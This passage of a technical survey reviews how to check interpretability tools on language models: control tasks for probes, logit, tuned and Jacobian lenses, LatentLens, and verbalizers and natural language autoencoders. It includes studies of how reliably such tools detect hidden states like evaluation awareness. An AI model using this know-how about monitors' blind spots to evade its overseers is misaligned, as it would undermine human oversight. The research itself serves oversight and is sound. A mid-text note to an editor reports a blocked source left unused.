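The prompting probe is an extreme case because its vectors enter the model and change the later activations. GPT-2's own layers can then help learn the arbitrary tags, which makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from the probe's. Li and colleagues leave open why their probe fails so completely on random weights. The problem is milder for ordinary probes, but their control scores still depend on both the probe and the activations it reads, so a researcher can't assume that a probe's selectivity on one model or layer will hold on another.

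### Changing what the text means

A random tag for each word is also a much simpler function than most concepts of interest. A probe could fail to memorize these tags and still be able to work out a label from several clues in the text. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a control closer in difficulty to the real task. They trained a language model on programs and probed its activations for what the programs do. For the control, they kept the programs and activations, changed the meaning of the programming language, and retrained the probe to predict what the same programs would do under the new meaning.

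A robot starts at (0, 0) facing north and runs the program "move, turn left, move". It goes to (0, 1), turns west and ends at (−1, 1). If the meanings of "move" and "turn left" are exchanged, the robot instead turns west, moves to (−1, 0) and turns south. Working out the result from the program text takes about the same effort under either set of rules. So if the activations contain only the text and the probe does the interpreting, the probe should learn both versions about equally well. If the model has already interpreted the program under the original rules, the probe should do better on the original version.

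The new meaning has to be one that a probe can't easily compute from the original. Exchanging "turn left" and "turn right" would turn every path into its mirror image, so a probe could find the original position in the activations and flip a sign. It would then do well on the changed meaning even if the model had done all the interpreting. The method also requires a domain with explicit rules that a researcher can rewrite and apply automatically. Programs and board games have such rules, but deception doesn't, so researchers can't define an alternative meaning for it and automatically relabel transcripts.

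### Controls for labels without word types

Many current probes predict a property of a whole statement or of one moment in a long transcript. There may be no word type to which a random label could belong, and most statements occur only once. The researcher then has to find some other recurring feature that the probe might exploit and build the control around that. (A difference-of-means direction, which nobody trains, calls for controls of a different kind.)

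Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used the position of a token. They studied chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks. They inserted the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the prompt asked for the answer alone. They labeled the activation "recovering" if the second run answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe predicted these labels on questions outside its training set with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

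Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by estimating how far along the chain it is, without any information about whether this particular activation leads to the answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to measure this:

- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label, so that a probe can succeed only by recognizing positions. It is the direct counterpart of a random tag for each word.
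- The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at each position. If 30 of 100 activations at the tenth token are recovering, 30 still are afterwards, but chance decides which ones. A probe can succeed only by learning the success rate of each position.

Measured by AUROC instead of accuracy, mean selectivity was 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen against the origin control, and 0.284 and 0.263 against the within-position control. The within-position control probes had mean AUROCs of 0.552 and 0.532, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so position explains little of the original result. Despite these averages, Qwen's probe clearly failed on one task, which was about judging causes, with an AUROC of 0.524 and a within-position selectivity of 0.042.

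The within-position control is more informative because it preserves the real relation between position and success, while the origin control replaces it with an arbitrary one that may be harder to learn. Neither control accounts for other features that recur across chains. Shuffling labels among questions also breaks any link between a label and the difficulty of its question, so a probe that only recognized easy questions would still outperform one trained on shuffled labels. To check for this, one could shuffle the labels among each question's activations, which keeps the question's success rate and randomizes only where in the chain the successes occur.

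## Checking lenses, which turn activations into single words

Researchers can check a probe by randomizing its concept labels, but a lens has no such labels. Instead, they look for revealing words near the top of the lens's list. For example, given the prompt "The currency of the country where sushi comes from is the", a middle layer's list might begin with "Japan". This could mean that the model identified the country on its way to "yen". But the lens may also favor "Japan" regardless of what the model has identified, or it may list "yen" because it has learned to predict the answer. The likelihood of each error depends on how the researcher obtained the lens.

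### The logit lens

The logit lens treats an activation from an intermediate layer as if it came from the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives its formula as

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Here h is the activation, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step. W_U is the model's output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying the rescaled activation by W_U gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the rescaled activation is (2, 1), and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Japan" with the row (1, 0) and "yen" with the row (0, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

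The logit lens is not trained, so it cannot have memorized a concept. It assumes that a middle layer stores "Japan" along the same direction as the last layer. Because layers add their updates to a running sum, this is often roughly true near the output, but less so in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes earlier work which found that the logit lens favors some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on two model families, BLOOM and OPT.

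Even a lens without fitted parameters can produce results that don't come from the activation, because the output step favors common words. In an independent test on GPT-2 small, the constant that this step adds to each token's score correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. At the lowest layer, the model's eventual next token had a median rank of 43 in the logit lens's list, but this fell to 910 after the tester subtracted the constant. Much of the lens's apparent success at that layer therefore came from a preference for commas, spaces and other frequent tokens that doesn't depend on the activation.

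### The tuned lens and the skipped step

The tuned lens corrects for the change of directions between layers by fitting a map for each layer. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the map as

ĥ = h + Wh + b,

after which the output matrix turns ĥ into word probabilities q. If activations have 4,096 entries, W and b together contain about 16.8 million numbers per layer. Training starts from W = 0 and adjusts these numbers to minimize the divergence between q and the model's own final prediction p:

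KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(word) · log₂[p(word) / q(word)].

The lens's training target comes from the model, not from human labels for concepts such as deception or Japan. The lens therefore can't learn a labeler's concept that the model lacks, as a probe can. It can still learn how middle-layer activations relate to final answers.

If a lens gives the same output q for a group of activations, the divergence is smallest when q is the average of the model's final predictions for that group. Suppose the activations encode that the sentence is about Japan and asks for a currency, but the model has not yet computed the answer. Its final prediction gives "yen" a probability of 0.9 and "Japan" 0.01. A lens that outputs the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. A lens that outputs the intermediate step, with 0.9 on "Japan" and 0.01 on "yen", has a divergence of 0.89 × log₂ 90, or about 5.8 bits. Training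 therefore pushes the lens to compute "yen" from "Japan" and "currency" itself wherever an affine map can do so.

If a tuned lens ranks "yen" first at layer 12 of 40, then layer 12 contains enough information for a simple function to predict the answer, but the model itself may not have reached the answer by then. The absence of "Japan" from the list is even weaker evidence, because the lens isn't trained to show it.

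### A lens trained on the true answer

Researchers can also train a tuned lens on the correct answer instead of the model's prediction. Balcells, Lee and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), using a setting where the correct probabilities are known exactly. They gave six open models long sequences of letters from 40 artificial random processes. Each process has a few hidden states, and its current state determines how likely each letter is and which state follows. The letters alone don't reveal the state with certainty, so the best predictor keeps a running probability for each state. It uses these probabilities, together called the belief state, to compute how likely each letter is to come next.

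For most combinations of model and process, a lens trained on the true next-letter probabilities came closer to them than the model's output did. Balcells and colleagues infer that the activations contain information about the process that the output reflects imperfectly. A lens trained on the model's output could hardly have shown this, because it is trained to reproduce that output, including its errors.

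But a lens trained on the truth is a probe, and it can learn part of the task. It might combine traces of recent letters into a better prediction than the model makes. The study's linear probes for the belief state give some idea of how much this matters. Their best R², the share of variance they explain, ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes, while probes trained on shuffled belief states explained very little. The shuffled control rules out chance fits, but the probes could still be calculating beliefs from the letters.

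A second control in the study addresses that possibility better. Balcells and colleagues took activations from a sequence produced by one process and trained probes to predict the beliefs that a different process would imply for the same letters. If the activations held only the first process's beliefs, these probes could do no better than a linear prediction from those beliefs. The probes' performance correlated with that of the linear prediction across pairs of processes, which suggests that the activations carry information specific to the process. But the probes did notably better than the linear prediction, so they also drew on more general information in the activations. Some of a truth-trained lens's advantage over the model's output could also come from such general information.

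### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It has no prediction target. It asks how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final-layer state, at the same position and at later ones. As Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, restate it, the lens for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], averaged over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t,

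lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. If raising the first entry of h_ℓ by 0.01 raises the first entry of the final state by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.01, then the first column of the table begins with 2 and −1. Researchers build the lens by computing these tables for about a thousand ordinary prompts and averaging them into one matrix per layer. The logit lens is the special case in which this matrix is the identity.

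The averaging explains how the J-lens could show an intermediate step that the tuned lens skips. Suppose that strengthening "Japan" in an activation always raises the later score for "Japan" by 0.5. It also raises the score for "yen" by 1.2 in the one prompt out of ten that asks for a currency, but leaves it unchanged in the other nine. The average increases are 0.5 for "Japan" and 0.12 for "yen", so the lens ranks "Japan" first even on the currency question.

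The choice of fitting prompts can change a J-lens reading even when the model and the activation stay the same. If half of the fitting prompts had asked about currencies, the average for "yen" in the same calculation would have been 0.6, and the lens would have listed it first. The reading describes what an activation tends to make the model produce across the fitting corpus, which can differ from what the activation does in the prompt being read.

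Barez and colleagues similarly write in their survey that the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, whereas the J-lens describes how a representation influences outputs, which also makes its directions more useful for interventions. They list two limits of the J-lens: it works best within a certain range of layers, and it operates mainly on single tokens.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give an example of the second limit. They had Llama-3.1-8B complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole", which is two tokens. At layer 24, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth. A reader who sees only that word cannot tell whether it refers to a black hole or to something else that is black.

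Gong and colleagues' own method, Concept Lens, uses such fragments and the prompt to propose whole phrases, then scores each phrase against the activation. Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the version built on the J-lens placed the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for Template Lens, which needs a list of concepts in advance. When they added the right phrase to the candidates, the scoring step put it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. Most failures therefore occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. Because the proposal step also uses the prompt, a model can produce "black hole" from text about gravity and trapped light, so only the score against the activation is evidence about the activation.

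### How much the average hides

A single matrix has to represent Jacobians that differ greatly across positions and prompts. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of the large values link a position to its own output or a neighboring one. Others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many positions.

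They then rebuilt the lens from only the largest Jacobians and tested it on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts, such as multi-step questions, arithmetic and poetry. They based the score on how often a concept appeared in the top ten across layers and positions.

| Position pairs used to build the lens | Average score | Score on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 |
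| Largest 20% | 22.14 | 16.35 |
| Largest 1% | 16.45 | 13.26 |
| All except a position's effect on itself | 15.02 | 16.75 |

Keeping the largest 20% improved the average result but not the result on multi-step questions, which are usually used to demonstrate lenses. The lens is fairly sensitive to a choice that has nothing to do with the concept, and the best choice depends on the task. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* replaces the single average with a weighted combination of eight averages per layer, one for each cluster of similar activations. This may suit the model better, but it gives the researcher more to fit.

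### Two replications with different results

The J-lens did poorly in an independent test on GPT-2. The tester checked the code by setting the matrix to the identity, which reproduced the logit lens exactly, and by comparing the computed sensitivities with the effects of real perturbations. The first measure was the rank that each lens gave to the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium model (355 million). At the remaining layer, the ranks were 221 and 220.

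This measure favors the logit lens, because the J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token. For the second measure, which is closer to the J-lens's purpose, the tester compared the probabilities that the lenses gave to the tokens one to five places ahead, at layer 9 of the small model. At every distance, the J-lens gave the right token about 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability than the logit lens did (a gap of 8 to 9 nats). Neither measure tests whether a lens recovers a concept, such as "Japan", that a model can hold without ever writing the word.

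Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the result. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but this was still far behind the logit lens. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only because it ranked common tokens highly regardless of the activation. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever reached the top of its list, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

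A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger model, was more favorable. It used a lens fitted on only 25 prompts of 128 tokens, skipping the first four tokens of each, and reproduced several of the original findings. It also found four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean", that rose in the lens's list when a text was ambiguous. For example, they rose at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," where the text turns out to be a song or poem. The tokens were much rarer when the surrounding text made the genre clear.

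The lens can show these Chinese phrases only because Qwen's vocabulary happens to have single tokens for them. A model without such tokens could be in the same state, and no lens of this kind would show it. The authors regard the finding as preliminary and consider the J-lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

The two replications don't contradict each other, because they differ in model size, measures and criteria for success. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The replications show that a researcher cannot assume the J-lens is better on a new model.

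### Is an averaged Jacobian different from a regression?

The main argument for the J-lens over the tuned lens is that one comes from the model's causal structure and the other from correlations in a training corpus. Yan and colleagues prove a result that seems to undermine this. Let h be an activation and y = f(h) the average final-layer state at the present and later positions. The best linear prediction of y from h, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

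W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

If h follows a Gaussian distribution, this slope equals the average Jacobian, E[∂f/∂h]. The proof uses integration by parts to rewrite the average Jacobian as an average of products of y and the relative change in the density of h. For a Gaussian, that relative change is a linear function of h, so the average reduces to a covariance.

The function f(h) = h³ shows both the result and its limits. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of the derivative 3h² is 3, and so is the least-squares slope, E[h⁴]/E[h²]. If h is uniform between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 but the least-squares slope is 0.6. Real activations are not Gaussian. Yan and colleagues find that in Qwen3-8B, the error this causes and the error from replacing a nonlinear function with a linear one both shrink toward the last layer. They offer this as an explanation for the J-lens's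 failure in early layers, and describe their work as still in progress.

The theorem weakens the contrast in one respect. If a regression on ordinary text can give nearly the same matrix, then a matrix derived from gradients needs the same checks as a trained tool. Both depend on a corpus and can fail where activations are unusual.

The theorem doesn't make the J-lens equivalent to a tuned lens, for two reasons. First, the regression in the theorem predicts future final-layer states, while the tuned lens predicts the distribution of the next token. Second, the theorem treats the final state as a function of the one activation h, but in a real model it also depends on activations at other positions, which correlate with h. Suppose that y = h + c, where c comes from another position, both h and c have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The Jacobian holds c fixed and gives a slope of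 1. A regression of y on h gives 1.8, because its slope includes part of the effect of c. A lens fitted by regression can therefore show words that come from the context, which the Jacobian would leave out. Fitting both matrices on the same corpus would measure how large this difference is in practice.

### When a lens finds nothing

An activation can have content that could be put into words even when a lens returns an unreadable list of words for it, though researchers sometimes assume otherwise. Krojer and colleagues show this for models that process images. Such a model cuts an image into patches, and a small network called a connector turns each patch into a visual token, a vector that enters the language model as if it were a word. The logit lens makes few of these tokens readable, especially in early layers.

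LatentLens compares activations with other activations instead of with the output matrix. It works in three steps.

1. Run about three million image captions through the language model and store activations of their words at eight layers.
2. Take the activation of a visual token and find the five stored activations that point in the most similar directions.
3. Return the words, with their captions, from which those five came.

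A patch showing a church tower might return "clocks" from the caption "large tower with clocks". Krojer and colleagues then had GPT-5 judge whether any of the five words related to the patch or the image. It agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. The table gives the percentage of visual tokens that GPT-5 judged interpretable, averaged across layers.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
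|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

For the first pair, a researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that 93% of the visual tokens have no readable content. The tuned lens, which is trained on the model's output, did not help, although Krojer and colleagues fitted it on more than a million visual tokens. Both lenses read activations as predictions of the next word. For an image patch containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible continuation.

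The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. The judge saw whole words from LatentLens but often fragments from the other lenses. The stored words also come from image captions, and words like "background" suit almost any picture. Krojer and colleagues trained one connector only to report whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. Its visual tokens shared no neighbors with those of the original OLMo-7B and CLIP model, yet the judge still called about 38% of them interpretable, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper" and "outside". But after only 100 steps of ordinary training, the figure was 11.7%, so not every set of vectors gets a high score. One could measure how much of a score comes from generic words by showing the judge each list next to a patch from a different image.

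### Controls for any lens

Before running a lens, a researcher should write down which words would count as a hit and which layers and positions to search. Gong and colleagues, for example, fixed their band of layers before the evaluation. Searching more layers and positions makes a chance hit more likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a word picked at random has a 0.01% chance of appearing in a given top-ten list. A search over 40 layers and 20 positions produces 800 lists, so the chance of at least one hit is about 8% if the lists are independent. For a common word with a 0.5% chance per list, it is 98%.

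The choice of words can also determine the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.531 for one way of scoring the J-lens and 0.717 for an extended word list scored as a difference. Once the words and the search area are fixed, four controls apply to any lens.

1. Matched control words. Score each target word on the other prompts as well as on its own, so that "Japan" also serves as a control for a question about Brazil. This keeps word frequency the same and exposes a lens that always lists the same words. Suppose the J-lens finds the right word in 30 of 50 prompts, and finds words moved from other prompts in 12 of 50. The result to report is 60% − 24% = 36 points. Tokens that belong to both a target and its control should count for neither, a rule that *Silent Dissent* (2026) applies to the names of entities.

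2. The plain logit lens. Run it on the same activations with the same words. If it finds 26 targets and 10 control words, its result is 32 points, and the fitted lens has added only 4. A classifier that sees just the text is a useful second baseline. In an informal test on Qwen2.5-7B, a J-lens detector for whether the model had silently followed a hint scored 0.746, and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance.

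3. A second fitting corpus. Refit the lens on different text and compare the lists. If "Japan" is near the top with encyclopedia articles but not with conversations, the reading depends on the corpus. A lens fitted on a base model may also not suit the version trained to follow instructions. For Gemma, *Silent Dissent* therefore refitted the J-lens on the instruction-tuned model and kept the base model's lens as a second readout. LatentLens held up fairly well when Krojer and colleagues cut its corpus to 1%, with 67.3% of visual tokens interpretable compared with 71.6%, but a smaller sample of the same captions is a milder test than a different kind of text.

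4. A random model. Keep the model's word vectors and output matrix, replace the layers between them with random weights, and fit the lens again. Any hits that remain come from the words of the prompt, the output matrix or the fitting procedure. If the random model still gives 20 of the 36 points, at most 16 can be evidence of what the trained layers compute.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (S5). According to the researcher's note, the tool blocked this paper as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it at another address. The researcher asked for your confirmation, which I did not find. The section therefore lacks the paper's comparison figures and robustness checks, and its account of the J-lens and its limits relies on the other pages and your brief. If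 you clear the paper for use, I can add the missing material.

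## Checking models that describe activations in sentences

A lens returns a list of single words, so a researcher who sees "Japan" still has to guess how the model was using that concept. A verbalizer writes whole sentences, and might report that the text is a question about the currency of the country where sushi comes from. This sentence is easier to use than a word list but harder to check, because the verbalizer had already learned from its training data that sushi is Japanese and that Japan uses the yen. It can therefore write both facts whether or not the target model has retrieved them.

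### How four kinds of verbalizer work

Patchscopes requires no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target model. A researcher runs the target model on a text and stores the activation at the last token. The researcher then runs the copy on a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", overwrites one of its activations with the stored one, and lets it continue the sentence. If the verbalizer is a different model, the researcher must first fit an affine map that translates between the two models' activations. Researchers evaluating Patchscopes usually insert the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and count a question as answered correctly if the right answer appears in any of the outputs. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so it gets 32 attempts at each question.

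Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The training examples come from conversations in which an instruction sets a property in advance, such as that the assistant will bring up quantum mechanics. The verbalizer receives a question, such as how the assistant engages the user, along with activations from the conversation. It learns to give the answer that follows from the instruction. LIT supplies the activations of all tokens at one layer, whereas Patchscopes supplies a single activation.

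An activation oracle also answers a researcher's questions, usually after extra training on ordinary text. In one version of this training, called PastLens, the model receives one activation and must reproduce up to 50 tokens that came just before it. This helps the model answer questions later, but also trains it to recover the input text.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't take a question as input. One language model describes an activation, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards reconstructions that are close to the original.

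A true statement from any of these tools may come from what the target model computed, from input text that the activation still carries, or from facts the verbalizer learned in its own training. The last source is a much smaller problem for a probe, which learns only from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang could therefore measure a probe's contribution by retraining it on random labels. Retraining a verbalizer this way would not reliably remove facts it had already learned, such as where sushi comes from. The problem is hardest to detect when the verbalizer is a copy of the target model, because both models have then learned the same facts.

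### Questions that the input text already answers

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether Patchscopes and LIT convey privileged information, which they define as information a researcher can get by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. A verbalizer that only elaborates on the input conveys none, because the researcher already has the input.

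Their first test used questions from earlier studies of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same language model the input text and the question without any activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table gives accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, which served as both target and verbalizer. The last column shows results from their second test.

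| Question | Patchscopes | LIT | Original text, no activations | Text reconstructed from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
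| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With the text alone, the model averaged 0.64, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes. On Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.68 with the text alone, 0.61 with LIT and 0.27 with Patchscopes. With Llama, LIT beat the text-only baseline by a statistically significant margin on both questions about athletes, but with Ministral it did worse than the baseline on athletes' sports. The scoring may also slightly favor LIT, because it learns in training to answer briefly, while an untrained model can use up its 20 tokens before giving the answer.

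The equal averages show that these questions can't test whether LIT uses anything beyond the text, so a high score on them is not evidence of privileged information. The equal averages don't prove, however, that LIT ignores the activations.

The second test examined whether activations contain enough of the input text for a verbalizer to answer from that text alone. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages that didn't include the test questions. They then gave the reconstructed text, without the activations, to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore do as well as LIT by recovering the text and then answering as any language model would.

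A single activation is harder to turn back into text. The best combination of models averaged about 0.3 from one activation, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes, which had an attempt at every layer of the verbalizer. When Li and colleagues limited Patchscopes to one attempt, at layer 15, its average fell to about 0.1.

### When the verbalizer and the target know different facts

A third test used facts that only the target model knew. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies and on interviews with them. In the first version, the attributes matched stereotypes about the names. LIT named the right country 72% of the time and the text-only model 36%, although neither had learned anything about these people.

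Li and colleagues then shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model on the result. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Given the new target's activations, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes more often than those the target had learned. This would happen if the verbalizer recovered a name from the activation and guessed the attributes from it. For example, a Japanese-sounding name would lead it to answer "sushi" whatever the target had learned about the person.

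In the last version, both the names and the attributes were made up, so stereotypes were no help. The table gives accuracies averaged over the six attributes.

| Target knows the facts | Verbalizer knows the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The strongest evidence against the verbalizers is that they did about as well when the target model contained none of the facts as when it contained all of them. Guessing explains some of this, because Li and colleagues had already reduced the possible answers to at most ten per attribute. With ten equally common answers, one guess is right 10% of the time. Patchscopes gets many guesses, so its score of 0.37 is hard to interpret. LIT gets only one guess, and much of its score of 0.27 probably comes from facts in the verbalizer's own weights.

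The zeros for a verbalizer that doesn't know the facts are less informative. The target model could answer questions about the invented people, but its activations may have carried little of that knowledge at the layers the verbalizers read. A linear probe trained on those activations averaged only 0.25 when choosing among ten or fewer possible answers. The verbalizers would also have had to produce made-up words they had never seen.

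### Rebuilding the activation from its description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, presents natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which check each description against the activation itself and so need no questions with known answers.

The verbalizer in an NLA has the same architecture as the target model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one token's vector, and writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor consists of the target model's first layers, up to the layer of the activation. It reads the description z and returns a vector AR(z). Training minimizes the average squared distance between this vector and the original activation h:

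L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²].

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, then FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0.

If both models start as plain copies of the target, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. Claude doesn't see the activations. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from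 the list. The warm start yields an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction, which raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs the paper evaluates.

The descriptions also became more useful for predicting known properties of the text or the model's behavior, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five of their tests. The improvements therefore show that the descriptions contain more information, but not that they contain anything a language model couldn't infer from the input.

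One of their case studies is more persuasive because the researchers could confirm its finding without trusting the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In a transcript with a Russian answer, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. As further support, they cite steering with edited descriptions and agreement with sparse autoencoder features.

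### Good reconstructions from false sentences

The loss doesn't require a description to be true. Suppose a verbalizer writes "The text mentions Tuesday" for every soup review and "The text mentions Friday" for every bread review. The reconstructor can learn to return a typical soup activation for "Tuesday" and a typical bread activation for "Friday". If these are the only two kinds of text, the reconstructions will be good even though no review mentions a day of the week. In some early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw FVE rise while the descriptions became garbled.

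In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in general terms that a successful reconstruction shows that a sentence has enough information to identify an activation, but that the sentence can still be wrong about what the activation does.

FVE is also an average over everything that varies between activations. If the difference between suspecting a test and not suspecting one accounts for 1% of the variance, an NLA could be wrong about it every time and still reach an FVE of 0.99.

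On one publicly released NLA, Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The reconstructor scored how well each description fitted an activation. When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, the activation's own description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, the original scored higher only 60.2% of the time, with a sample size of 35. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

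The reconstructor had advantages over a human reader, since it was trained with the verbalizer and could use the real activation. But Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's original description as true, and such descriptions contain false claims. If the changed claim was already false, there is little reason to expect the judge to pick the original. The 60.2% figure therefore probably understates how well the judge would do with claims known to be true.

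Another difficulty is that the reconstructor must return a single vector. Suppose, in one dimension, that one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits activations spread smoothly around 0 with a variance of 1. The best reconstruction is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1, so training doesn't favor the description that matches the real distribution. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) proposes Flow-NLA, which models the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary NLA training while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

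### Themes, details and repeated claims

A confabulation is a specific false claim in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the Opus 4.6 NLA confabulates about its input text, where claims can be checked. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and judged each one against the text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names or details. A later independent study found that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

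The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the NLA wrongly said that a text about Korean historical records referred to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the Joseon dynasty's official annals. A reader who trusted only the theme of that claim would have been right.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim made at the final token was more likely to be true if it had appeared at earlier ones. In practice, they use repetition as a sign of reliability. But neighboring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer reads all of them. A guess that the verbalizer tends to make, such as mentioning the Joseon dynasty for any text on Korean history, will therefore recur too.

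They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences held on average but were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

An informal test on Qwen 3.6 27B suggests why. A judge model rated about 90% of the NLA's names, numbers and quotations as unsupported by the text. Replacing these with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while replacing the general content, such as topic and style, lowered it by 0.072. The false details therefore helped the reconstructor. For example, if a text is about online maps, "Bing Maps" can be false but still indicate the right topic, whereas "Stripe" would suggest payments. This is consistent with the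 result for deleted claims, because a replacement adds a misleading clue as well as removing a useful one.

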